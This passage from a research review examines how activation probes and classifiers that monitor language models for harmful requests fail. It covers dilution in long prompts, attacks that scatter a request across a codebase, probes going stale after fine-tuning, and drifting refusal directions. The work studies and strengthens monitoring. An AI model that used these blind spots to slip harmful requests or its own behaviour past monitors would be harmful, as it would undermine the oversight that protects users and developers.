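| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 21.93% |
| Maximum throughout, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 38.14% |
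| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |

The rolling-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests was trained without long prompts. The attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better but cost 22 times as much to train, because the activations for so many tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The test included at most 436 long attacks, so a gap of one or two percentage points is only a handful of prompts.

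The researchers also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. After trying about 2,500 designs, it arrived at rules similar to taking the maximum. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of long harmless prompts, although the search had used some long prompts to compare candidates.

The weighted error alone is a poor measure of how well a probe detects long attacks. The mean probe missed nearly all of them, yet its weighted error was less than a third of the error for the attention-trained probe with a maximum, which missed none. The weights make sense for a service with few attackers, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can exploit it by writing a long prompt.

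### Why averages miss attacks and maximums raise false alarms

Suppose a monitor averages the scores of all tokens in a prompt and raises an alarm when the mean is above zero. A harmful request has 200 tokens that each score +4, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the mean is (800 − 200)/400 = +1.5, and the monitor raises an alarm. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, dilution lowers the mean to (800 − 99,800)/100,000 = −0.99, and it raises no alarm. The mean drops below zero once the prompt passes 1,000 tokens, when the request makes up less than a fifth of the text. Lowering the threshold to −0.995 would not help, because the means of harmless prompts are bound to vary by more than 0.01.

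Attention only delays the problem. If each harmful token counts 20 times as much as any other token, the prompt can grow to about 16,000 tokens before the score becomes negative. To keep the score from becoming negative at a million tokens, each harmful token would have to count about 1,250 times as much. Training on short prompts does little to push a probe toward such a high ratio, because a ratio of 20 already puts 95% of the weight on the harmful tokens in the 400-token prompt.

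Adding tokens can raise the maximum score but never lower it. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of n scores is then roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, which is 3.5 for 400 tokens, 4.8 for 100,000 and 5.3 for a million. Even this slow growth causes many more false alarms. With a threshold of +3, each harmless token has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of triggering an alarm, so a harmless prompt triggers one 1.3% of the time if it has 400 tokens and 96% of the time if it has 100,000.

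Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10, or 0.32. In a million harmless tokens, the highest average is then only about −1 + 0.32 × 5.3 = +0.7, while a window inside the harmful request still averages about +4. A threshold of +2 therefore works at every length in the example. The moving average in the table gives half its weight to the latest token, so it reduces the standard deviation only to 0.58. This may partly explain why it raised more false alarms than the selected probe.

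Neighbouring tokens in real text do not vary independently. A harmless security library may contain long stretches of alarming words, and averaging over ten tokens does little to cancel out their effect. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples of probes that relied too heavily on such words and could not tell a discussion of game strategy from real harmful intent.

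Rolling windows also need the harmful tokens to be close together. If the 200 tokens in the example were scattered one at a time, a plain ten-token average would never exceed (4 − 9)/10 = −0.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attacks that scatter pieces of a question among the functions of a codebase and tell the model to put them back together. The paper's solution is to monitor the model's reply along with the prompt, since the pieces often come together in the reply. Kramár and colleagues tested only monitors of prompts.

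### Whether the signal survives

The linear probe with moving averages had the same kind of training as the one with the mean. The researchers changed only how they combined the token scores and set the threshold, and the share of long attacks missed fell from 99.13% to 1.73%. If the surrounding code had erased the signal or turned it far from the probe's direction, combining the scores differently would not have reduced the misses this much.

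Catching every attack proves nothing if the probe also flags most harmless prompts, so both error rates matter. They set a minimum for AUROC. If a probe catches a share t of attacks and flags a share f of harmless prompts, it ranks every attack it catches above every harmless prompt it passes, so

AUROC ≥ t(1 − f)

This gives at least 0.983 × 0.865 = 0.85 for the linear probe with moving averages. It gives at least 0.970 × 0.988 = 0.96 for the selected probe, on prompts roughly a hundred times longer than the longest attacks in its main training set. The lower bound for the 20-head maximum is only 0.18, which is too low to show whether the signal survived.

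The failures of the mean and attention probes therefore came mainly from aggregation. This is good news for misuse monitors, but the test was favourable in that the harmful request stayed in one piece and the code around it gave the model no new role to play. The truth probes that Lampinen and colleagues studied reversed within a few turns, and no aggregation rule would have corrected them. The result also does not show whether steering works on long inputs, since a steering vector has no token scores to combine.

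### Conversations and second opinions

The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that began as innocent conversations and became malicious over several turns. Length is unlikely to be the main cause, because the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.34%. The 41 training examples may have been too few, or the harmful intent may have been clear only from several turns together. The linear probe with moving averages missed 5.41%, but flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe missed 42.46% of short attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

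Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The system allows prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty is large enough that this ranking could be wrong.

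A cascade does not fix dilution, because it passes an input to the language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. The diluted attack in the earlier example scored −0.99, nearly the same as harmless text, so it would never reach the language model. The language model must also find a short request in a very long prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41%.

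### Deployed probes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Cunningham and colleagues built a similar cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all layers as the model writes and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller Claude model. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens. Much shorter and much longer windows both let more attacks through, which fits the trade-off between noise and dilution.

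In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. The comparisons of probe designs cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they don't measure how well the probe works at a million tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was introducing probes to flag potential misuse in real time as Claude's cybersecurity abilities grew.

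OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. When a classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the reply until a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system as a whole caught 94.8% of harmful biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. OpenAI does not break these figures down by length, so they cannot be used to check the Gemini results. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

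### Dilution and length in text classifiers

In the Gemini tests, longer prompts were also more diluted. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated the effects of length and dilution for 15 guardrails, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. One set of tests surrounded a harmful passage with harmless Wikipedia text. The other repeated the harmful passage until it filled the same length, so the text grew longer without becoming diluted.

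| Text around the harmful passage | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76.04% | 25.10% | 50.94 points |
| Copies of the passage | 85.41% | 67.50% | 17.91 points |

If the two effects add up, length accounts for about a third of the loss and dilution for the rest. This split is rough, because a passage repeated dozens of times is an unusual input and gives the guardrail many chances to detect the harm. Some of the loss also came from unreadable output rather than failed detection. With harmless filler at the greatest length, one guardrail's output was unreadable 39.71% of the time, and the researchers counted those cases as errors.

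Chen and colleagues then examined the last token of the input, where the model produces its answer, in six guardrails. As the harmless text grew, the share of that token's attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the "unsafe" answer became less likely relative to the "safe" one. Restricting the guardrails to the harmful passage raised average recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Restricting them to the same amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%, so the gain did not come from shortening the input. Splitting long texts into chunks and checking each one, with settings chosen according to length, improved the guardrails' average performance by 22% across five benchmarks.

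The guardrails' internal attention had the same weakness as the attention probe. A probe that reads only the last token depends on the model to gather evidence from the rest of the text. If the model's attention dilutes that evidence, the activation at the last token changes, and no rule for combining scores can recover the lost evidence. The same failure can therefore come from how scores are combined, when a probe scores every token, or from a changed representation, when it reads only the last one.

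Length also appears to affect how well models judge individual passages. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences and asked which were harmful. Each sentence received its own verdict, so averaging could not hide the harmful ones. Recall still fell as the lists grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and the models generally found harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning of a list. But the models had to give the numbers of all the harmful sentences in one answer, so they may have recognised some that they failed to list.

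### Refusals under padding

The monitored model's behaviour can change with length too. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents harmful tasks that required tools, such as a simulated search engine, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80%. By 200,000 tokens it had fallen to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

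Fewer refusals did not necessarily mean that more harmful tasks were completed, because the models also became less capable. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it could largely no longer do the work. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of its extra refusals had causes other than safety training. For both models, padding before the task did less damage than padding after it, possibly because the instructions were then closer to the point where the agent had to act on them.

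These shifts show that a long context changes how models process a request, but Hadeliya and colleagues did not record activations. A model might still represent the request as harmful but fail to act on that information, or it might no longer represent the harm clearly. In the first case, a probe could still catch requests that the model no longer refuses.

### An experiment to separate the causes

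Aggregation explains nearly all the long attacks that the Gemini probes missed. About a third of the recall that text guardrails lose is still lost without dilution, and changed representations may account for some of that. How much they contribute to the refusal results is unknown.

Later tokens cannot change the activations of earlier ones, so varying the position of a harmful request can help separate the effects of aggregation from those of changed activations. If the request comes first, its activations are the same however much text follows, so any fall in the score of a probe that reads every token must come from aggregation. If the request comes last, the preceding text can also change its activations. Kramár and colleagues built prompts of both kinds, but their main results combine them. Separate error rates for each position would help distinguish the two causes.

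A fuller experiment would put the same harmful and harmless requests after texts of increasing length and apply a frozen probe only to the tokens of the request. Because the number of scored tokens would be fixed, neither dilution nor the growing maximum could affect the result, so a drop in AUROC would mean that the representation had changed. Refitting the probe at each length would help show whether the signal had moved or disappeared. Using code, ordinary chat and role-play as the preceding text would separate the effect of length from that of content.

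## Before-and-after tests of frozen probes under model updates

Duan ran the most direct test of how an update affects a frozen probe, scoring the same prompts before and after a range of updates.

### Two models and twelve updates

Duan fitted linear probes to two small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes served as four monitors, one each for harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe used the activations from one of six layers at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. Duan fitted five probes per layer on different subsamples of the training data.

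Five of the updates quantised the model. The simplest form of quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a fixed set of values, 256 with 8 bits or 16 with 4 bits. Some methods instead choose the rounding to change the model's outputs as little as possible. One of the five updates also rounded the activations.

Three updates used LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices. One of these adapters learned general instructions, one learned safe refusals, and one learned to rewrite text without personal information. Duan tested each adapter again after adding BA permanently to W ("merging"). The twelfth update used QLoRA, which saves memory by quantising W first and training the addition on top, giving Q(W) + BA. The QLoRA adapter learned only safety behaviour.

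A "cell" is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample. Three quantisation methods had no public Gemma version, which left 2,520 cells. Duan calls a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more a "big drop" and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update an "operational failure".

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
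| Quantisation with optimised rounding | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan's explanation is that quantisation aims to preserve the model's outputs, while fine-tuning does not. That can't be the whole reason, because a model's internal representations can rotate away from a probe while its outputs stay the same. It probably matters more that rounding errors are small and partly cancel, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights in a coordinated way.

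The table has fewer independent results than cells. LoRA and merged LoRA had large drops in almost exactly the same cells, which is expected because merging changes only how the same sum is computed. The fine-tuning results therefore come from eight separately trained adapters, four per model. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if every cell were independent. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, which matters when the typical loss is 0.037.

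### Privacy probes fail most

The results for each monitor pool all the updates, including quantisation, which had almost no effect. Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 big drops, so the rates for fine-tuning alone can be estimated to within a few percentage points.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Operational failures, all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
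| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 31% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

Part of this range comes from the AUROC scale, which is compressed near 1. If the scores are Gaussian, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose over a third of the separation between its two classes to fall by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only about a fifth. The privacy probe also started much closer to the 0.70 limit. Even so, it does seem to be more fragile than the refusal probe, because its median loss is about 32% of the separation, against 8% for the refusal probe.

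Duan suggests that personal information, such as a phone number in an otherwise ordinary text, may occupy directions in which activations vary little and which fine-tuning easily disturbs. The privacy adapter may also have retrained the features the probe reads, but this can't account for much of the loss, because in a smaller set of three fine-tunes the privacy probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each one, including safety training. The refusal probe stayed fairly stable even when the training was about refusals.

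AUROC understates the damage for a monitor in use. It equals the average recall over all false-alarm rates f from 0 to 1:

AUROC = ∫ recall(f) df

A service that tolerates 1% false alarms uses only the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate f is at most 0.01, which contributes at most 0.01 to AUROC. Recall in that range could therefore fall sharply with little change in AUROC. For the harmfulness probe, the median loss of AUROC over all updates was 0.024, but recall at 1% false alarms fell by 10 percentage points. For the high-stakes probe, AUROC fell by 0.014 and recall by 12 points. At 5% false alarms, the privacy probe lost the most recall, 14 points.

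The recall figures at a 1% false-alarm rate are noisy because each monitor had about 150 negative test prompts, so recall depends on the one or two that score highest. The figures also apply only if the developer resets the threshold after the update to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. A monitor that keeps its old threshold can do better or worse.

### Evidence that the signal moved

To find out whether fine-tuning had erased the signals, Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 cells and calculated how much of the loss they recovered:

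recovery = (A_refitted − A_frozen) / (A_before − A_frozen)

Each A is an AUROC, and the first two are measured on the updated model. The median recovery was 98%. For example, recovery is 98% if a probe falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and a refitted one reaches 0.948. So in most of these cells, the updated model still separated the two classes about as well as before, but along a different direction. A map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted without labels, also restored stale probes.

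The sample is small, and the signal could have weakened in a few cells without this showing in the median. Duan also did not identify which internal directions moved.

The main results all come from probes that read prompts. In a check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's responses lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompts. If that holds more widely, monitors that read what a model writes will degrade faster than the probes in the main results. The high-stakes monitor is another weakness because its examples are synthetic, with matched templates for high and low stakes. Excluding it raises the rate of big drops after LoRA to 48%, so the contrast with quantisation does not depend on it.

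### Predicting which probes will go stale

Testing every probe after every update takes work, so Duan trained models to predict each cell's change in AUROC from information available before testing. The inputs included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and the distance between the two classes in the old activations.

Much of the variation follows simple patterns; for example, privacy probes do badly. Duan therefore compared the learned predictors with lookup tables that return the average change for similar cells, such as those with the same monitor and layer. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

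| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Duan decided in advance to count a gain of 0.05 as success, and the predictors achieved it everywhere except on an unseen model. If a developer can recheck only 30% of the cells, choosing them by predicted risk finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods do.

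The two largest gains may be overstated. When Duan leaves out merged LoRA, for example, the training data still includes ordinary LoRA, which gives almost identical results. A learned predictor can use features such as the purpose of the update to link the two, while a lookup table with no entry for merged LoRA falls back on broader averages. Leaving out both LoRA and merged LoRA would be a fairer test of a new kind of update.

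The predictor's failure on unseen models is hard to interpret because there were only two models, so it had to learn from one and extrapolate to the other. But developers face this case when they move to a new base model, and the results give no reason to rely on prediction there. Duan recommends using predictions to decide what to check first, not to replace checking.

### A replication that disagrees about refusal

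Bakker and Louizos's *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports a similar test on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The probes used XSTest, the dataset also used for Duan's refusal monitor. It pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process. The models were then fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples of refusals.

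| Model | Loss of AUROC, quantisation | Loss of AUROC, LoRA | Loss of AUROC, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.023–0.036 | 0.080–0.097 | 0.093–0.098 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.002–0.003 | 0.051–0.081 | 0.048–0.058 |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning appeared here too, although the smaller model was less robust to quantisation than Duan's results suggest, mostly because of one layer. The ranking of monitors differed. Duan's most stable probe was the refusal probe, which had large drops in at most 12% of cells after fine-tuning, but here the same kind of probe lost about 0.05 or more on average in every fine-tuned condition.

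The cause of the disagreement is unclear. Details of the fine-tuning, such as its data or learning rate, may matter as much as the property the probe reads. The amount of data alone does not explain the losses, since 512 examples caused smaller losses than 256 in some conditions. Stability in one study is therefore weak grounds for exempting a monitor from retesting.

The replication also casts doubt on whether QLoRA is especially harmful. Duan compared a QLoRA adapter trained for safety with an average over three kinds of LoRA adapter. Bakker and Louizos used the same refusal data for both methods, and neither was consistently worse.

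### Larger models and full post-training

Much heavier updates can leave a probe's ranking almost intact. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted XSTest probes to four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the base model and to a reasoning model made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

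The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. If rotation alone had reduced the separation, probes on the distilled models should have kept a fraction of the available separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82–86%. They kept 88–98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

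The frozen probes fit the updated models slightly less well, but their performance changed little because the updated models separated the prompts more clearly than the base models did. In all eight comparisons, a probe refitted to the updated model beat the frozen one by 0.006 to 0.033.

The position a probe reads may help explain why a few hundred LoRA examples can do more damage than this. Tsatsos gave the models plain text and averaged the last eight tokens of the prompt. Duan read one token at the end of a chat-formatted prompt, which is normally part of the chat format rather than the user's words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes transferred with little loss when they read the text being judged, but post-training reorganised the activations at the position where the answer forms. Laubrock also copied activations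 between versions of two models that had checkpoints from each stage. From the middle layers on, activations after the text carried the change in the model's judgments of whether a human or an AI had written it, while activations of the text itself did not.

This explanation is plausible but untested on Duan's updates. Fitting probes at both positions, before and after the same fine-tune, would test it. The property being probed may also matter, since Tsatsos tested only harmful requests, and nobody seems to have tried a privacy probe on these larger successors.

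Other base-to-chat results are also fairly encouraging. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), probes fitted on base models often predicted answers that the chat versions would give only when jailbroken. Probes can also stay accurate as pretraining continues. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted probes at one point in training to predict whether a model would answer correctly. One type kept an AUROC of about 0.75 from step 200,000 to the final checkpoint, but the AUROC of a LoRA-based probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

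The effect of post-training on a model's representations seems to depend on the kind of training. Tsatsos excluded models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely changed, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 to the base model's. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through its published stages. The accuracy of refitted probes rose from 79% to 95% at supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, then levelled off through the later preference and reinforcement stages. Because the probes were refitted, the result doesn't show whether an old probe would still have worked, but it suggests testing frozen probes after supervised fine-tuning first.

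The best evidence for a 70-billion-parameter model comes from training that deliberately changes beliefs. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that present invented companies and people as real. They used truth probes fitted before this training to distinguish real entities from fictional ones. After the training, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3 14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama 3.3 70B.

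A lower score here does not necessarily mean that the probe was stale. The fine-tuned Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, so a working truth probe should also have become worse at separating fact from fiction. The two models also came from different developers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that probes hold up better on larger models, but it does show that a frozen probe can remain accurate on a large model after substantial fine-tuning.

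### Thresholds after an update

A probe can still rank inputs well after a model update even if its old threshold no longer works well. Shire and Kim found this with public model updates, and Tsatsos's results show the same problem with distilled models. At their default threshold, the probes Tsatsos tested flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. AUROC, which measures ranking, changed little.

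The threshold can fail in the other direction after harmful fine-tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that frozen probes kept an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995 on six models that had lost their refusals, but the old threshold was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 cases. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training against a probe can also move activations across its fixed boundary while a refitted probe still finds the signal.

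Duan's "big drop" and "operational failure" categories use only AUROC, so they would miss failures like these. Quantised models may also have such failures, even though the benchmark reported no failures for them.

### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes, and training a new one takes much more compute. Researchers test them by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicts text. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, autoencoders trained on base models worked nearly as well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. For Mistral, the base autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance by this measure, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. But transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B.

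OpenAI researchers reused an autoencoder in this way on a much larger model, GPT-4o. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model and applied it to chat conversations with post-trained versions. They used it to look for features linked to misaligned behaviour, which is evidence that it remained useful, but they did not set out to measure how much it had degraded.

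An autoencoder can also perform well on text on average but distort the signal a monitor needs. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared autoencoders on a Gemma chat model and found that the base version predicted text about as well as one further trained on chat data. But the base version's reconstruction of the direction associated with refusal had a cosine of only 0.86 with the original (an angle of about 31°), compared with 0.98 (about 11°) for the chat-trained version. Developers who want to reuse an autoencoder for safety monitoring should therefore test the features they intend to monitor.

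## Following representations through training

A before-and-after test can show that a probe is no longer valid, but not when the change happened or whether it was continuing. To find out, researchers repeat the same measurement at many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They also need to estimate noise, because two measurements of the same checkpoint differ slightly, and this difference can be mistaken for a change in the representations.

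### Two trillion tokens of code

Among studies of language models, Wilam comes closest to repeating the month-long recordings of neurons. The study follows OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code, through 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. It tracks 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for" or a built-in function.

For each construct, Wilam generated prompts in which a token serves its grammatical function, such as "for" at the start of a loop, and prompts in which it does not, for example because it is inside a comment. The neurons are the 147,456 hidden units of the model's feed-forward networks. A neuron's response to the construct is the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of prompt, scaled by how much its activation normally varies. Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest responses the construct's carriers.

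To estimate noise, Wilam generated all the prompts twice, with different surrounding code. At a single trained checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two versions overlapped by about 84%, so a 16% turnover between checkpoints is not evidence of change.

The model's behaviour settled early. For 16 constructs, Wilam could measure the loss at positions where the grammar largely determines the next token. From 84 billion tokens (4% of training) onward, this loss stayed flat in 20 of 24 series and rose in the other four.

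The model relied increasingly on the current carriers as training continued. At 4 billion tokens, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing a random set of the same size. This difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so an extra 0.40 nats cuts p by about a third (e⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.67).

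None of the 169 carrier sets stopped changing. After accounting for noise, checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart differed in 40% of their carriers soon after behaviour settled, and still in 30% late in training.

Wilam had recorded in advance a prediction that most of the sets would settle. To check that the analysis could detect settling, Wilam added artificial settling to the measured series. The analysis detected more than 99% of abrupt cases and nearly all gradual cases that began by 500 billion tokens. It missed every gradual case that began at a trillion tokens or later, so the carriers may have been settling slowly near the end of training.

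In an earlier version of the analysis, twelve constructs appeared to settle at the same late checkpoint only because of how the checkpoints were paired. The analysis compared each checkpoint with a later one, and near the end of training only close neighbours were left to compare. With less time between checkpoints there was less turnover, which looked like stability.

### Monitoring neurons or directions

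Wilam also took the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens and removed them from the final model, where only 14% of them were still carriers. Removing them raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random sets did (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42), so the old set could not be distinguished from a random one. The test covered only 14 constructs, so the old carriers may still have had some effect, but it was clearly smaller than that of the current ones.

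Linear probes on the activations had a median accuracy of 0.998–0.999 at the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran them. The constructs stayed easy to read even as the neurons carrying them changed. These figures measure how readable a construct is at each checkpoint, but not how long a frozen probe stays accurate.

A monitor that tracks a fixed list of neurons would therefore go out of date even if the model behaved the same. No complete carrier set ever returned, but 57% of the neurons that left one later did, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside it, so a monitor with a longer list might last longer.

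A probe on the residual stream could keep working when a monitor on a single neuron fails. Each feed-forward neuron writes to the residual stream along an output direction. Suppose neuron A writes a signal along direction u, and later in training neuron B takes over and writes along the same u. A monitor on neuron A loses the signal, but a probe that reads u still picks it up. Wilam's study tracked neurons rather than residual-stream directions, so its results are consistent both with this case and with one where the direction rotates as its neurons change.

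At about 4.2 million tokens a step, 20,000 steps is 84 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning uses. The study is therefore a warning for developers who use the same monitor throughout long pretraining, but it is much weaker evidence about brief updates.

### Stable features and changing neurons

According to Wilam's review, Nandan and colleagues found much more stability in GPT-2 Small. They reported that over 80% of its "universal" neurons, which have close counterparts in models trained from other random starting points, persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues looked for the neurons that mattered most for particular facts in OLMo 7B, they found at most 10.2% overlap between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart.

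These results can all be right because the researchers tracked different things. Choosing neurons that recur across training runs probably favours stable ones, whereas the neurons behind a single fact or construct may be easier to replace.

Some components of a system can keep changing while others persist. Yao and colleagues, whom Wilam also reviews, studied how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. Accuracy settled by training step 2,000, but the attention heads responsible kept changing. The number of neurons involved fell from 555 to a few dozen, and this smaller set largely persisted.

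That final group may have been stable because of how its neurons were selected. Its small size doesn't explain the stability, because Wilam found similar turnover in sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons. Yao and colleagues chose neurons by their contribution to the model's answer, while Wilam chose those that responded most strongly, and a neuron can respond strongly without contributing much to the answer. If the selection method is the reason, neurons chosen for their causal effect would make a longer-lasting monitor, but nobody has compared the two kinds directly.

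### How far refusal directions turn

The most detailed evidence on residual stream directions concerns refusal. At each checkpoint, researchers compute the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, then measure its cosine similarity to the original direction.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The direction drifted throughout training, most of all early on, and the change was already pronounced after one epoch. Tools that rely on this direction may therefore need rechecking after even a short fine-tune. Drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models but was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2. The layer a monitor reads can therefore affect how long it stays valid,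 and the safest layer differs between models.

These directions also depend on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating example answers, by imitating answers that include reasoning about safety, and by learning to prefer good answers over bad ones. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and preference training were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning. In the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the plain imitation and preference directions fell from 0.80 to 0.72, which means the angle grew from 37° to 44°. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because preference training used about 11,000 prompts and the other methods used 20,000.

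Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the noise by recomputing each direction on random subsets of the prompts. The resulting cosines were mostly above 0.9, but only 0.7–0.8 in some early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3 models. In those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between the directions from two training methods would be weak evidence that the methods differ, since different prompts alone can produce it.

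### Why a cosine does not settle the matter

A direction can rotate a long way without the model becoming less safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In some runs they added 500 safety examples, most of them harmful requests with refusals. In others they used the same examples only to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original model's.

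After training, they computed each model's new refusal direction and removed it from the activations, a test called ablation. If R is the refusal rate on harmful prompts before ablation and R₀ the rate after it, the share of refusals removed is

1 − R₀/R

| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful requests answered | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
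| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral, tasks and safety examples | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, tasks and matched outputs | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, tasks and safety examples | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
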